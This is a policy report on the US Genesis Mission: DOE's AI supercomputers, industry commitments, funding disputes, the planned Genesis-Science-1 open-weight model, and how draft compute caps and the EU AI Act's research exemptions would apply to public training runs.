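The projects described so far began with researchers who applied for time on machines built for simulation. On 24 November 2025, US President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme of AI for science, and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge of it. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission. DOE was already arranging for companies to put large AI machines at its laboratories, and AI developers have since promised the mission free use of their models.

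### The executive order and its platform

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The mission's best-known aim, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from a DOE press release, as McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The order sets no such target and does not define scientific productivity. It requires only a yearly report to the president on progress, including publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances".

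Its centrepiece is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect DOE's supercomputers and commercial cloud computing with federal datasets, simulation programs, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The order calls for using federal data "to train scientific foundation models", for "domain-specific foundation models" across the fields covered, and for computers that can support "large-scale model training". It does not mention or rule out a general language model. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the results Gil hoped for included frontier models tailored to science. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time, so this goal goes well beyond a model of fusion plasmas or proteins.

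Two groups of laboratory teams, the American Science Cloud and the Transformational AI Models Consortium, do most of the building. The American Science Cloud provides the shared computing, data and access controls. Department of Energy slides from March 2026 list training, inference (running a finished model) and simulation among its services. The consortium writes software for building and testing models, and has one team working on "AI Self Improvement" and another on "Safety and Security".

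The order gave DOE a series of deadlines, which fall on these dates when counted from 24 November 2025:

| Deadline | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the White House at least 20 scientific challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February |
| 22 February | Identify available computing resources | None required |
| 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | None required |
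| 22 July | Review robotic laboratories | None required |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | DOE unveiled the platform during the first year |
| 24 November | Report to the president | None required |

The White House had 30 days to expand the first list, and the 26 challenges came out within that time. Zhang (2026) records the date in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. It is less clear whether DOE met the August deadline. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, lists the unveiling of the platform among the year's achievements, but that could mean anything from a demonstration to a service that scientists rely on. The deadline was also hard to miss, because the order asked DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, if money was available.

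The 26 challenges range from designing materials and running particle accelerators to digitising eight decades of nuclear research. IFP objects that the Manhattan Project had only one goal, and that Congress needs clearer goals before it can hold DOE to account.

### Lux, Discovery, Equinox and Solstice

DOE announced four machines in October 2025, a month before the Genesis Mission order. Two are for Oak Ridge, home of Frontier, and two are for Argonne, home of Aurora.

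| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Argonne |
| Accelerators | About 10,000 AMD MI355X | AMD MI430X | About 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | About 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell |
| Main company partners | AMD, Oracle, HPE | AMD, HPE | NVIDIA, Oracle | NVIDIA, Oracle |
| Date planned in 2025 | Early 2026 | Delivery in 2028 | First half of 2026 | Not announced |

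Equinox alone would have almost as many accelerators as Alps, and Solstice would have more than one and a half times as many as Aurora. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calls Lux and Equinox "modest", a sign of how far commercial AI clusters have changed what counts as large. Oracle is a partner because it rents out computing through its cloud business and has experience installing large clusters quickly.

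The early dates were ambitious. In February 2026 Gil said that two supercomputers, presumably Lux and Equinox, would start at national laboratories within months, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 16, 2026* (2026). Lockwood's notes, which include events from March 2026, still describe Lux, Equinox and Solstice as future machines. In April Gil was still describing a gap in the government's AI supercomputing, and in June he called for "a new generation of AI supercomputers" to complement DOE's simulation machines. It is unclear how much of Solstice was running by late 2026. Discovery was still about two years from delivery.

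Some official figures give the impression that the new capacity is already in place. A 2026 Idaho National Laboratory presentation lists DOE's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaflops (4,000 exaflops) on about 230 megawatts of power. That is more than 170 times Aurora's performance of about 23 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. According to a footnote, the total is for low-precision arithmetic. It probably uses formats shorter than 16 bits and includes machines that were still being built.

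Whether the new machines can also run traditional simulations depends on the exact chips. By the 64-bit speeds that Świrydowicz and colleagues list, 10,000 MI355X chips would give Lux a peak of about 0.8 exaflops, more than half of Frontier's measured 1.35. Solstice could be far faster or far slower than Frontier, because NVIDIA sells very different chips under the Blackwell name:

- With 100,000 B200s, at 40 trillion operations a second each, it would reach 4 exaflops.
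- With 100,000 B300s, at 1.3 trillion each, it would reach 0.13 exaflops.

Lockwood expects Argonne's Solstice to use "B200 GPUs of some sort", which would make it powerful for simulation as well as AI. With B300s, it would be of little use for the 64-bit codes that fill much of Frontier's schedule, unless emulating 64-bit arithmetic in software works better than its critics expect. Discovery's MI430X is a safer choice for simulation because AMD designed it for scientific as well as AI work and kept more 64-bit hardware in it than in the MI455X, a related chip for AI data centres.

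### What changes when companies pay for the machine

DOE bought Frontier and Aurora in its usual way, by inviting bids, signing a contract with the winner and paying with money from Congress. It then gave most of the computing time to scientists through INCITE and similar programmes. Buying a machine this way takes years, partly because the laboratory specifies what it needs and has bidders run its test programs. Discovery, which Oak Ridge planned as OLCF-6, follows the same route, and FORGE was one of the benchmarks for it.

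The other three machines fall under a different arrangement. A DOE official said in October 2025 that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. The laboratory contributes a site, electricity, cooling and staff who know how to run large systems. DOE gets current chips within months, without waiting for Congress to approve the purchase, and the companies get a place to install a cluster when sites with enough power are scarce.

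The most important term is how the two sides divide the computing time, and the public documents give little detail about it. The March slides describe "novel public-private partnerships" and name the partners, but give no percentages. Half of Solstice would be 50,000 accelerators, more than four times as many as LUMI has, while a tenth would be 10,000, about the size of Equinox.

It is also unclear what the companies may do with their share of the machines. Companies that use INCITE have to pass a scientific review and pay for proprietary work. On a shared machine, a company gets computing time in return for the money it invested. Oracle rents computing to AI developers, so unless the contracts forbid it, its share of a machine at Argonne could be used to train a commercial model.

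Solstice also makes it harder to define a public supercomputer, because it will stand at a national laboratory and serve government scientists, but companies are providing the hardware. A rule that defined scientific computers by location would cover all of Solstice, while a rule based on who paid could exclude all of it, even the part that scientists use.

### What AI companies supply

DOE named companies as collaborators from the first day. The list on its website in November 2025 included Amazon's cloud division AWS, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025). AIP's *The Week of Dec 22, 2025* (2025) reports that the department signed agreements with 24 organisations in December. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. Most of the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which state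 an intention to work together and leave the details to later contracts.

The AI developers mainly offered access to their products. Google DeepMind opened its AI co-scientist, a multi-agent system that proposes and criticises hypotheses, to all 17 national laboratories. Anthropic offered its Claude models and a team of engineers to build tools for the laboratories. OpenAI had been working with the laboratories since early 2025, and its models were among those that some 1,500 scientists tested that February.

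In February 2026 DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium as a single point of contact for these partners. It runs working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, and helps members find partners within the consortium for funding applications. Membership grew from about 40 organisations in July to around 70 in November. According to the Idaho presentation, members "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens, expertise or other support. AI companies charge for use of their models by the token, so donated tokens give the recipient prepaid use of a model.

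The promised amounts rose quickly. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a page that the department keeps up to date, gives more than $800 million in commitments from partners in July 2026. Google's part included $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, according to AIP. In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists the largest:

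| Company | Commitment |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Eight others, including Anthropic and Google | $700 million |

Chip makers therefore account for at least five eighths of the total. By late November Gil's figure for all industry commitments was $2.5 billion.

These sums are hard to compare with government grants. Companies usually value credits at the price a customer would pay, which is much more than it costs them to serve one more request. Credits also expire, researchers may not use them all, and laboratories can't pay salaries with them. On the other hand, a scientist who would otherwise have bought the same service saves the full price, and few research groups could afford heavy use of the best commercial models.

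### What the companies get in return

In March 2026 DOE offered $293 million for projects on the Genesis Mission's challenges. Teams applying for the large awards, worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, needed an industry partner. Small teams, which could get $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, were encouraged to have one. When DOE chose the first 278 teams that summer, companies were the most common kind of participant, ahead of universities and national laboratories.

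Lockwood notes that the partners had to sign letters of commitment, which he describes as legally binding, whereas earlier calls had asked only for letters of support. He found it unclear what the companies stood to gain from the projects. AI developers probably gain thousands of expert users with hard problems, and a model that does well on these problems would be easier to sell to other laboratories and to industry. Chip makers probably gain scientific software written for their hardware, as AMD did on LUMI.

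Federal data could be worth more than either. Many of DOE's measurements and simulation results exist nowhere else, and AI developers are short of new high-quality data. The order neither gives companies a right to train their own models on this material nor forbids it. It directs DOE to write standard agreements on data use and model sharing, set rules for ownership and trade secrets, and vet everyone who seeks access. Whether a company can train its own models on the data will therefore depend on its contract with DOE.

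### Running a company's model and training one

OpenAI put a model on a national laboratory's supercomputer before the Genesis Mission existed. In January 2025 the company agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which uses the same GH200 chip as Alps and JUPITER. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons, were to share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, where staff could use the model on secret material that they could not send to a company's data centre.

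OpenAI trained that model on commercial machines, not on Venado, and Los Alamos received it already trained. Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training, which also processes trillions of tokens.

Argonne's online service gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that each of its first 8.7 million requests had gone to the 405-billion-parameter Llama and had involved 10,000 tokens, which is a generous assumption:

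**2 × 405 billion × 10,000 × 8.7 million ≈ 7.0 × 10²² FLOP**

That is slightly less than AuroraGPT-7B's training compute and about one-ninetieth of Apertus 70B's. A machine can therefore host a very capable model even if it has far too little capacity to train one.

The distinction between training a model and using one is less clear in practice. In reinforcement learning, which the Swiss team added to Apertus 1.5, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that pass a check. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, so someone who saw only the machine's activity could mistake it for ordinary use. A laboratory can also use a strong model to write training text for another one, and the order includes synthetic data from DOE's computers among the platform's datasets. The American Science Cloud plans to offer fine-tuning, a light form of further training, alongside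 its catalogue of models.

Much of what the companies have promised will not involve a public machine, because cloud credits and tokens usually pay for computing in a company's own data centre. A biologist at a national laboratory who uses Claude or Gemini through such an account is doing research on a commercial cluster, so a policy that protected only the laboratories' own computers would not cover that work.

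### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

The order committed no funding, McKenzie notes in *New fusion office created in DOE restructuring*. The order repeatedly makes tasks "subject to available appropriations", meaning money that Congress has already provided or may provide later. IFP finds that most of the mission's money has come from DOE's regular budget or from research funds that the laboratories control. This has led to a dispute over what the department is giving up to fund the mission.

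Lockwood argues that DOE has mostly relabelled existing spending. Of the first $320 million, announced in December 2025, $79 million went to SciDAC, a long-standing programme for scientific software, and $16 million to the DIII-D fusion experiment in San Diego. Only $70 million went to the American Science Cloud and the models consortium. As he understands it, DOE took the $293 million of March 2026 from the research budgets of its own programme offices, called it Genesis funding and made those offices' researchers compete to get it back.

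If the first charge is right and DOE only renames a project, the project keeps its money, but the public gets an inflated idea of the new investment. If the second is right and DOE moves money into a competition that requires AI and favours company partners, less money will be left for researchers whose work does not fit. Lockwood does not document the second charge in detail, but it is consistent with Congress not having voted a separate sum of that size for the mission.

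Cho reported similar fears after DOE reorganised its offices in November 2025, creating one for AI and quantum computing. Observers thought that the Office of Science, which pays for particle physics and much else, might shrink until it held only the programs that the new offices did not take. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one of them told him.

Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil "pushed back on reports" that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. At a House hearing in December 2025, he had said that the new offices' work complemented basic research, which had succeeded well enough that industries could be built on its results. In November 2026 he told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had spent many months asking Congress for more.

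Some of the pressure on other fields predates Genesis. In a letter about the 2026 budget, the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for DOE research, complained that core research funding had fallen 8.4% over two years. Most of that fall came before the mission began. The coalition also said that the Office of Science's 28 research facilities had enough money for only 88% of their operations. It did not oppose Genesis, but asked for the mission's funding to be added to the existing budget.

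The administration's own budget requests have made Gil's position harder to defend. For 2027 the president asked for a 15% cut to the Office of Science, while the House committee proposed a 1% increase, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026). The president requested $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research at universities, down from about $8.8 billion. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million but worried that it came with such a cut. He said the country needed both the new money and NSF's funding. An NSF representative replied that the work of NSF and the Department of Energy was complementary.

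In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described a much larger programme, with contributions from many other agencies. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the same day the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. If the total falls while one programme grows, other federally funded research has to shrink. DOE itself contributed just over $250 million to the first research awards, far less than the $5 billion announced.

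Congress has so far given the mission less than the administration wants. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Until the two chambers agree, the department is spending at 2026 levels under a temporary measure that expires on 11 December. Tight budgets also make the companies' offers more attractive, since Congress does not have to fund a machine that Oracle and NVIDIA pay for.

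### Access for allies

Critics have also complained that Genesis shuts out America's allies, and the order gives them some reason to. It describes a race for "global technology dominance", requires strict vetting of users and compliance with export controls, and mentions foreign partners in only one sentence, which asks the White House to identify opportunities for collaboration where appropriate. INCITE, by contrast, is open to applicants from any country.

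The complaint has been somewhat weaker since June 2026, when DOE announced a $1 billion research effort with two Japanese ministries. American national laboratories and Japanese institutes will form joint teams, beginning with laboratory systems that use AI and robots, according to the Potomac Officers Club. The agreement, the mission's first international partnership, also covers fusion, materials, biotechnology, quantum information and particle physics. Such partnerships are negotiated between governments. A researcher in a country without one can still apply for time on Frontier, but has no comparable way to get access to the Genesis platform.

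## 2026: Genesis-Science-1 and other models built for the Department of Energy

On 22 July 2026, DOE and Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced a language model for scientific work called Genesis-Science-1, or GS1. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes it as "trillion-parameter-class" and says its weights will be open. Most companies in the Genesis Mission offer DOE access to models they have already built, whereas Arcee is building one for the department. GS1 is far larger than any model the national laboratories have trained in full. AuroraGPT, Argonne's project, had reached 7 billion parameters by the end of 2025.

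### Who builds GS1 and what it is for

According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, Arcee will prepare the training data, pretrain and post-train the model, and write the software through which it acts. Scientists at the national laboratories will choose the research tasks, supply data and programs, design tests, and judge the results. Any material from the laboratories must first pass DOE's release review.

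The developers are building GS1 for situations such as a researcher inheriting an old Fortran program, a half-finished series of simulations and conflicting logs, then having to decide which results to trust and what to run next. GS1 will train in "workbenches" that recreate these situations, with the code, data, tools, partial results and error messages. The first areas are modernising supercomputer programs, analysing experiments, running simulation campaigns, materials science and energy systems.

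The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes the control system in which the model will work. Tools run in isolated environments, and the system records every prompt, code change and dataset so that another researcher can check the work. People approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. These safeguards are in the software around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights will be able to run GS1 without them.

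Open weights suit laboratories because a laboratory can keep one version of a model for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it on a closed network, while a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers online. Arcee praises Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, but says that institutions with sensitive work need to consider who trained a model and which country's laws apply to that developer.

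### Where the computing comes from

Arcee says it provides the computing for GS1. It wrote that it "will secure the compute" in its longer announcement and that it "has secured the compute" in its blog post. The Department of Energy's August press release on the open models programme (Department of Energy, 2026) does not mention who supplies the computing, and neither does the department's application portal, which Argonne hosts.

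Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, was describing the mission as a whole when he said it turns "our laboratories, our data, our computing" into an engine of discovery. He also said that GS1 puts this idea to work, but about the model's training, he said only that it would be trained on the laboratories' "real work".

Arcee does not say where the machines are, and "secure" could mean that it rented the computing, borrowed it or received it as a gift. Both partners invite infrastructure providers to offer extra capacity, so a laboratory machine could still play some part. The main source is most likely a commercial cluster, since Arcee used one for its earlier models. In that case, DOE's first open-weight model would be trained mainly on a company's computers, and an exemption that covered only laboratory supercomputers would not protect that training.

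### How outsiders contribute

DOE and Arcee are asking universities, companies, non-profits and other laboratories for two kinds of material:

| | Foundation-stage data | Post-training data and environments |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Scientific text, code, documentation and structured collections | Worked examples, workflow environments, reinforcement-learning tasks, tests and graders |
| First deadline for applications | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
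| Delivery, if selected | 28 August | 14 September |

The post-training material matters most for turning a model that predicts text into one that can carry out research tasks. For example, a laboratory could contribute an old simulation program and ask for a version that runs on GPUs. A grader could run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, and the model would learn from the attempts that passed.

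A poor grader can reward the wrong behaviour, for example by accepting a program that just stores the expected answers. Many research decisions also have no single right answer, so the programme calls for scoring rubrics and experts as well as automatic tests. It also calls for held-out evaluations, which are tasks that the developers keep out of training so that a model cannot score well from memory.

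Applications go through five review gates:

1. scientific fit
2. rights and handling of the material
3. readiness of the experts and evaluations
4. technical integration
5. final selection

The application contains only a description of the material. Contributors keep ownership of their material and set the terms of use. Selected contributors get early access to test the model and credit in the technical report. According to the portal, DOE governs the review with advice from universities, laboratories and companies.

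In the first round, only two weeks separated the deadline for foundation-stage applications from the delivery date, and the review had to fit in between. Arcee says the most useful material is "often messy", full of partial runs and compiler errors, but such records take time to sort and clear for release. The first round therefore probably favoured groups whose data were already clean. DOE expects further deadlines every three months, and its portal refers to "future pretraining cycles", so later contributions may go into later models.

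### Trinity Large as a guide to scale

Arcee has not published how many parameters GS1 will use per token or how much text it will train on. The best guide is Trinity Large, the company's biggest released model. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. They trained it on 17 trillion tokens:

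**6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is about a fifth of the training compute of Apertus 70B and sixteen times that of AuroraGPT-7B.

The Decoder reports that the run used 2,048 NVIDIA B300s for 33 days, or about 1.6 million GPU-hours. Each chip therefore did about 227 trillion useful operations a second, compared with 304 trillion for each of the Swiss team's older GH200s. Part of the difference is probably because the model uses so few of its parameters at a time that it does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. The B300s were also brand new and had recurrent faults.

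On paper, Argonne had enough computing time for a run of this size. At the efficiency that the AuroraGPT team assumed in 2024, training Trinity Large would take about 430,000 node-hours on Aurora, less than the smallest usual INCITE award. Arcee's main contribution to GS1 may therefore be a tested training recipe and a team that has recently trained a large model.

Part of that recipe deals with uneven use of the experts. In most layers, Trinity Large sends each token to one expert that is always active and to 4 of 256 others. If a few experts get most of the text, they slow down the run and the rest learn little. Developers usually add a correction to each expert's score, raising it by a fixed step when the expert is underused and lowering it when it is overused. With a fixed step the corrections never settle, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this had made their early runs unstable.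 They made the step depend on the imbalance:

**step = 0.0005 × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) ÷ average load)**

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. An expert with half the average load gets 76% of the largest possible step, and one 5% below average gets 10%. The team also smoothed the steps over time. Together with other changes, this let the final run finish without a sudden jump in prediction error.

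Each training step eventually processed 134 million tokens, eight times as many as for Apertus. The Frontier tests of 2023 did not settle whether training stays stable with batches this large. Sirovatka and colleagues used Muon, a newer optimiser that works better with them. Very large batches are therefore less of an obstacle to using most of a machine such as Aurora than they seemed in 2023.

Companies now get around the shortage of good training data by generating synthetic data. For this project, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of text and code, mostly by rewriting good web pages in other styles and formats. The proportion of code, mathematics and science in the training data increased as training went on.

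Arcee spent about $20 million on salaries, data and computing to build its entire 2025 range of models, including Trinity Large. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports that this was 65% to 70% of the company's capital. Investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion in September 2026.

### What a trillion parameters could mean

Since only active parameters count, a model with exactly 1 trillion parameters could take very different amounts of training compute:

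| Share of parameters active | Tokens, trillions | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25%, as in Trinity Large | 17 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.25% | 30 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 30 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 17 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

The last case is very unlikely, because Arcee is building GS1 on the next generation of its Trinity models, and the current ones all use a mixture-of-experts design. In the first case, GS1 would use half as much training compute as Apertus 70B, which has a fourteenth as many parameters.

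The first case would also take about 82 days on a cluster like the one Arcee used for Trinity Large. A run that began on 28 August, when the first outside text was due, would end in mid-November, leaving about six weeks for post-training before the end of the year. Arcee could have saved time by using a bigger cluster, or by starting on general text and adding the scientific material later.

Arcee promised in July to release GS1 "later this year" with its weights, a technical report, and public examples of the workbenches and of the model's work. Neither partner has promised to publish the full training data, whereas the Swiss team behind Apertus made it possible to rebuild that model's data. As of early December 2026, Arcee appears not to have released GS1. The company's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, offers three Trinity models and mentions GS1 only as an announcement. No test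 results are available yet to show whether GS1 is better at science than the general models that laboratories can already use.

### Company models tuned for DOE

GS1 is part of a much wider programme. Lockwood's breakdown of DOE's December 2025 funding lists $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) and $40 million for the American Science Cloud. ModCon's funding is one and a half times what Arcee spent on its 2025 models, but the consortium works on many kinds of model and on methods for testing them.

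The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, divides the team's work into companies' reasoning models that DOE tunes for its own use, foundation models for particular sciences, and agents. The team draws on staff from all 17 national laboratories and plans a shared catalogue in which each model comes with a description of its data and links to the software it needs.

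Tuning a company's model on examples from DOE's own work takes far less computing than pretraining. Tuning a model the size of Trinity Large on 1 billion tokens of laboratory documents would take 6 × 13 billion × 1 billion ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/17,000 of its pretraining compute.

The American start-up Reflection AI is one source of such models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (May 2026) reported that the company would give DOE models to customise with the department's data and would use DOE's computers in Genesis research projects. The announcement called the company the "foundational intelligence layer" for the 17 laboratories. That was a large promise, since Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model to the public. The arrangement is the reverse of Arcee's in one respect, because a company's model runs on the government's machines.

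DOE has not named a finished, tuned reasoning model or published the size of one. Some company models are already in use for narrower tasks. Meta says Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses Meta's image models Segment Anything and DINO in some of the first Genesis projects.

### Models for one science

A domain foundation model learns from data in one field, such as protein structures or weather records, and scientists then adapt it to related tasks. It usually cannot hold a conversation or write a program. In one of DOE's newer projects, a team led by the University of California San Diego aims to enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models. RNA molecules fold into shapes that affect what they do in a cell, and the team hopes models that predict those shapes will help engineers design hardier crops and useful microbes.

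Other projects analyse measurements. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE’s Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science* mentions two at Argonne: Synapse, which speeds up image analysis, and Quarks to Cosmos, which combines large physics datasets.

The size of the computer a team uses is a poor sign of how general its model is. The AERIS weather model, for example, has a narrow purpose but used nearly all of Aurora.

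### Agents that run simulations and experiments

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. DOE wants agents to develop hypotheses, run simulations and operate experiments. The models team's fact sheet says these agents will build on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", so DOE supplies the tools and the scientific knowledge, while companies supply most of the general reasoning ability.

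MOAT-Core, a project led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will develop a shared system to design and run particle accelerators autonomously. The University of California, Irvine leads MAESTRO, in which several agents will help map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

The plans for running agents are enormous. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, another fact sheet from April 2026, aims to sustain "hundreds of agents" on long tasks and to serve "trillions of tokens per minute". For a model with 13 billion active parameters, a single trillion tokens a minute would require:

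**2 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a minute**

That is about 19 times what Aurora can do in 16-bit arithmetic, and 51 minutes at that rate would equal all the compute used to pretrain Trinity Large. Reusing earlier calculations for repeated text would reduce the work, and commercial clouds would supply part of the capacity. Even so, DOE would need far more computing to run models at this scale than to train one like Trinity Large.

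### The "Super Intelligence" awards

In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million and 6 smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. The announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the abbreviation SI where the department previously wrote AI. In AI policy, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The strictest proposals for compute caps aim to prevent such systems.

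The projects do not match that meaning, since at least nine of the twelve concern one field each, including fusion, particle physics, enzymes, rare-earth separation and the design of rugged microchips. Several project titles still use "AI", while DOE's descriptions underneath use "SI". Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for instance, will build an "AI-enabled" digital twin of its SPARC fusion device, so that operators can test settings on a computer model before trying them on the real machine. The average award of about $13 million must cover several years of research, so none of these projects could also afford to pretrain a leading general model.

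### How far DOE is pursuing frontier-style models

GS1's design is the strongest evidence of an ambition to build such models. GS1 will start from a general language model and will have to write code, use tools and recover from errors over long tasks, all abilities that commercial developers want in their own agents. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* bases its description on the programme's stated purpose rather than on these abilities. The planned workbenches include the programming tools and job schedulers that engineers use to train language models on supercomputers, so reinforcement learning on tasks in these workbenches could also make GS1 better at AI development.

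DOE also wants to be able to train large models on its own machines. In the infrastructure fact sheet, DOE promises a method for training models with several hundred billion to a trillion parameters, and the laboratories have already run short tests at that size on Frontier and Aurora. The fact sheet does not announce a training run, a dataset or a date.

The Department of Energy's official language is weaker evidence of what the laboratories are building because it changes with the audience. In *The Genesis Mission Platform*, the department calls the platform an "SI-driven discovery system". Elsewhere it says the mission is "AI for discovery, not automation", although MOAT-Core is meant to run accelerators autonomously.

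Most of the documented work is on narrow models and tools built around company models. DOE relies on Arcee to train the one large general model under way, and apparently to provide the computing too. Arcee's aims are more modest than "trillion-parameter-class" suggests. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, says the goal is to catch up with Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder found that the reasoning version of Trinity Large did well on agent tests but lagged in general reasoning.

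DOE is therefore pursuing frontier-style models mainly as a customer that supplies data, research tasks and expert judgement. It still directly helps make general models more capable, because good tasks and graders are scarce and its laboratories have thousands of people who can write them. DOE would become a developer if it used a machine such as Solstice for a long pretraining run. Its infrastructure plans allow for such a run, but no laboratory has yet announced one.

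## Compute limits and research exemptions in laws and draft treaties, applied to the public runs

No law in force caps how much compute a developer may use to train an AI model. The European Union, California and New York use training compute only to decide which developers have extra safety duties, and no public project has yet finished a run that reached their thresholds. Caps exist only in draft treaties, which no government has adopted. The main drafts, from 2023 and 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took six times that much compute.

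### The 2023 proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposes a single international laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member countries would prohibit all other training runs above a set amount of compute, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same laboratory with a global compute cap.

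Only MAGIC would be exempt, so the ban would cover a national laboratory such as Argonne like any company. Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC with CERN and the ITER fusion project, which control access to rare equipment by keeping it in one place. They also mention a looser version, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, in which existing national centres might find a role. Their ban would apply to any large enough run, whatever its purpose, so it would also stop a very large weather model, even though they wanted narrow models to flourish outside MAGIC.

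A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) provided the draft legal text. States would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Even the ten-step test of a trillion-parameter model on Frontier slightly exceeded the lower threshold. The ban covers "civilian or military" development, which includes government laboratories, and the draft has no exemption for science.

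Miotti's definition of a FLOP is a weak point because it counts 32-bit operations, while the public projects did most of their training in 16-bit arithmetic. Read literally, it would leave most of their work uncounted. If two 16-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, Apertus 70B would still have used three times the limit.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two exclusions for research, which Holistic AI's *Article 2* reproduces in their current form. The Act does not apply to models that developers build and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market.

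The first exclusion would cover a model of protein structures that only researchers use. It would not cover Apertus, which the Swiss team released for anyone to use and which a cantonal government uses for translation. The second exclusion covers Apertus during training but not after its release. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when scientists use them for research. The developer of a commercial chatbot must therefore still follow the rules when a European laboratory uses the chatbot.

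The Act gives government laboratories no general exemption. Its 2024 text defines a provider as a person, company, "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model and places it on the market, even free of charge. A DOE laboratory that released a general-purpose model in Europe would probably count as a provider. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could matter for a weapons laboratory but not for a civilian centre such as Jülich.

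The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports. Providers can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

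The EU counts cumulative training compute. The Swiss developers put the first Apertus 70B at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, and version 1.5 added about 8.4 × 10²³ in continued pretraining. The total of 7.6 × 10²⁴ is three quarters of the 10²⁵ threshold, and training on another 6 trillion tokens would take the model past it. Genesis-Science-1 could be above or below the threshold, since its compute is unknown.

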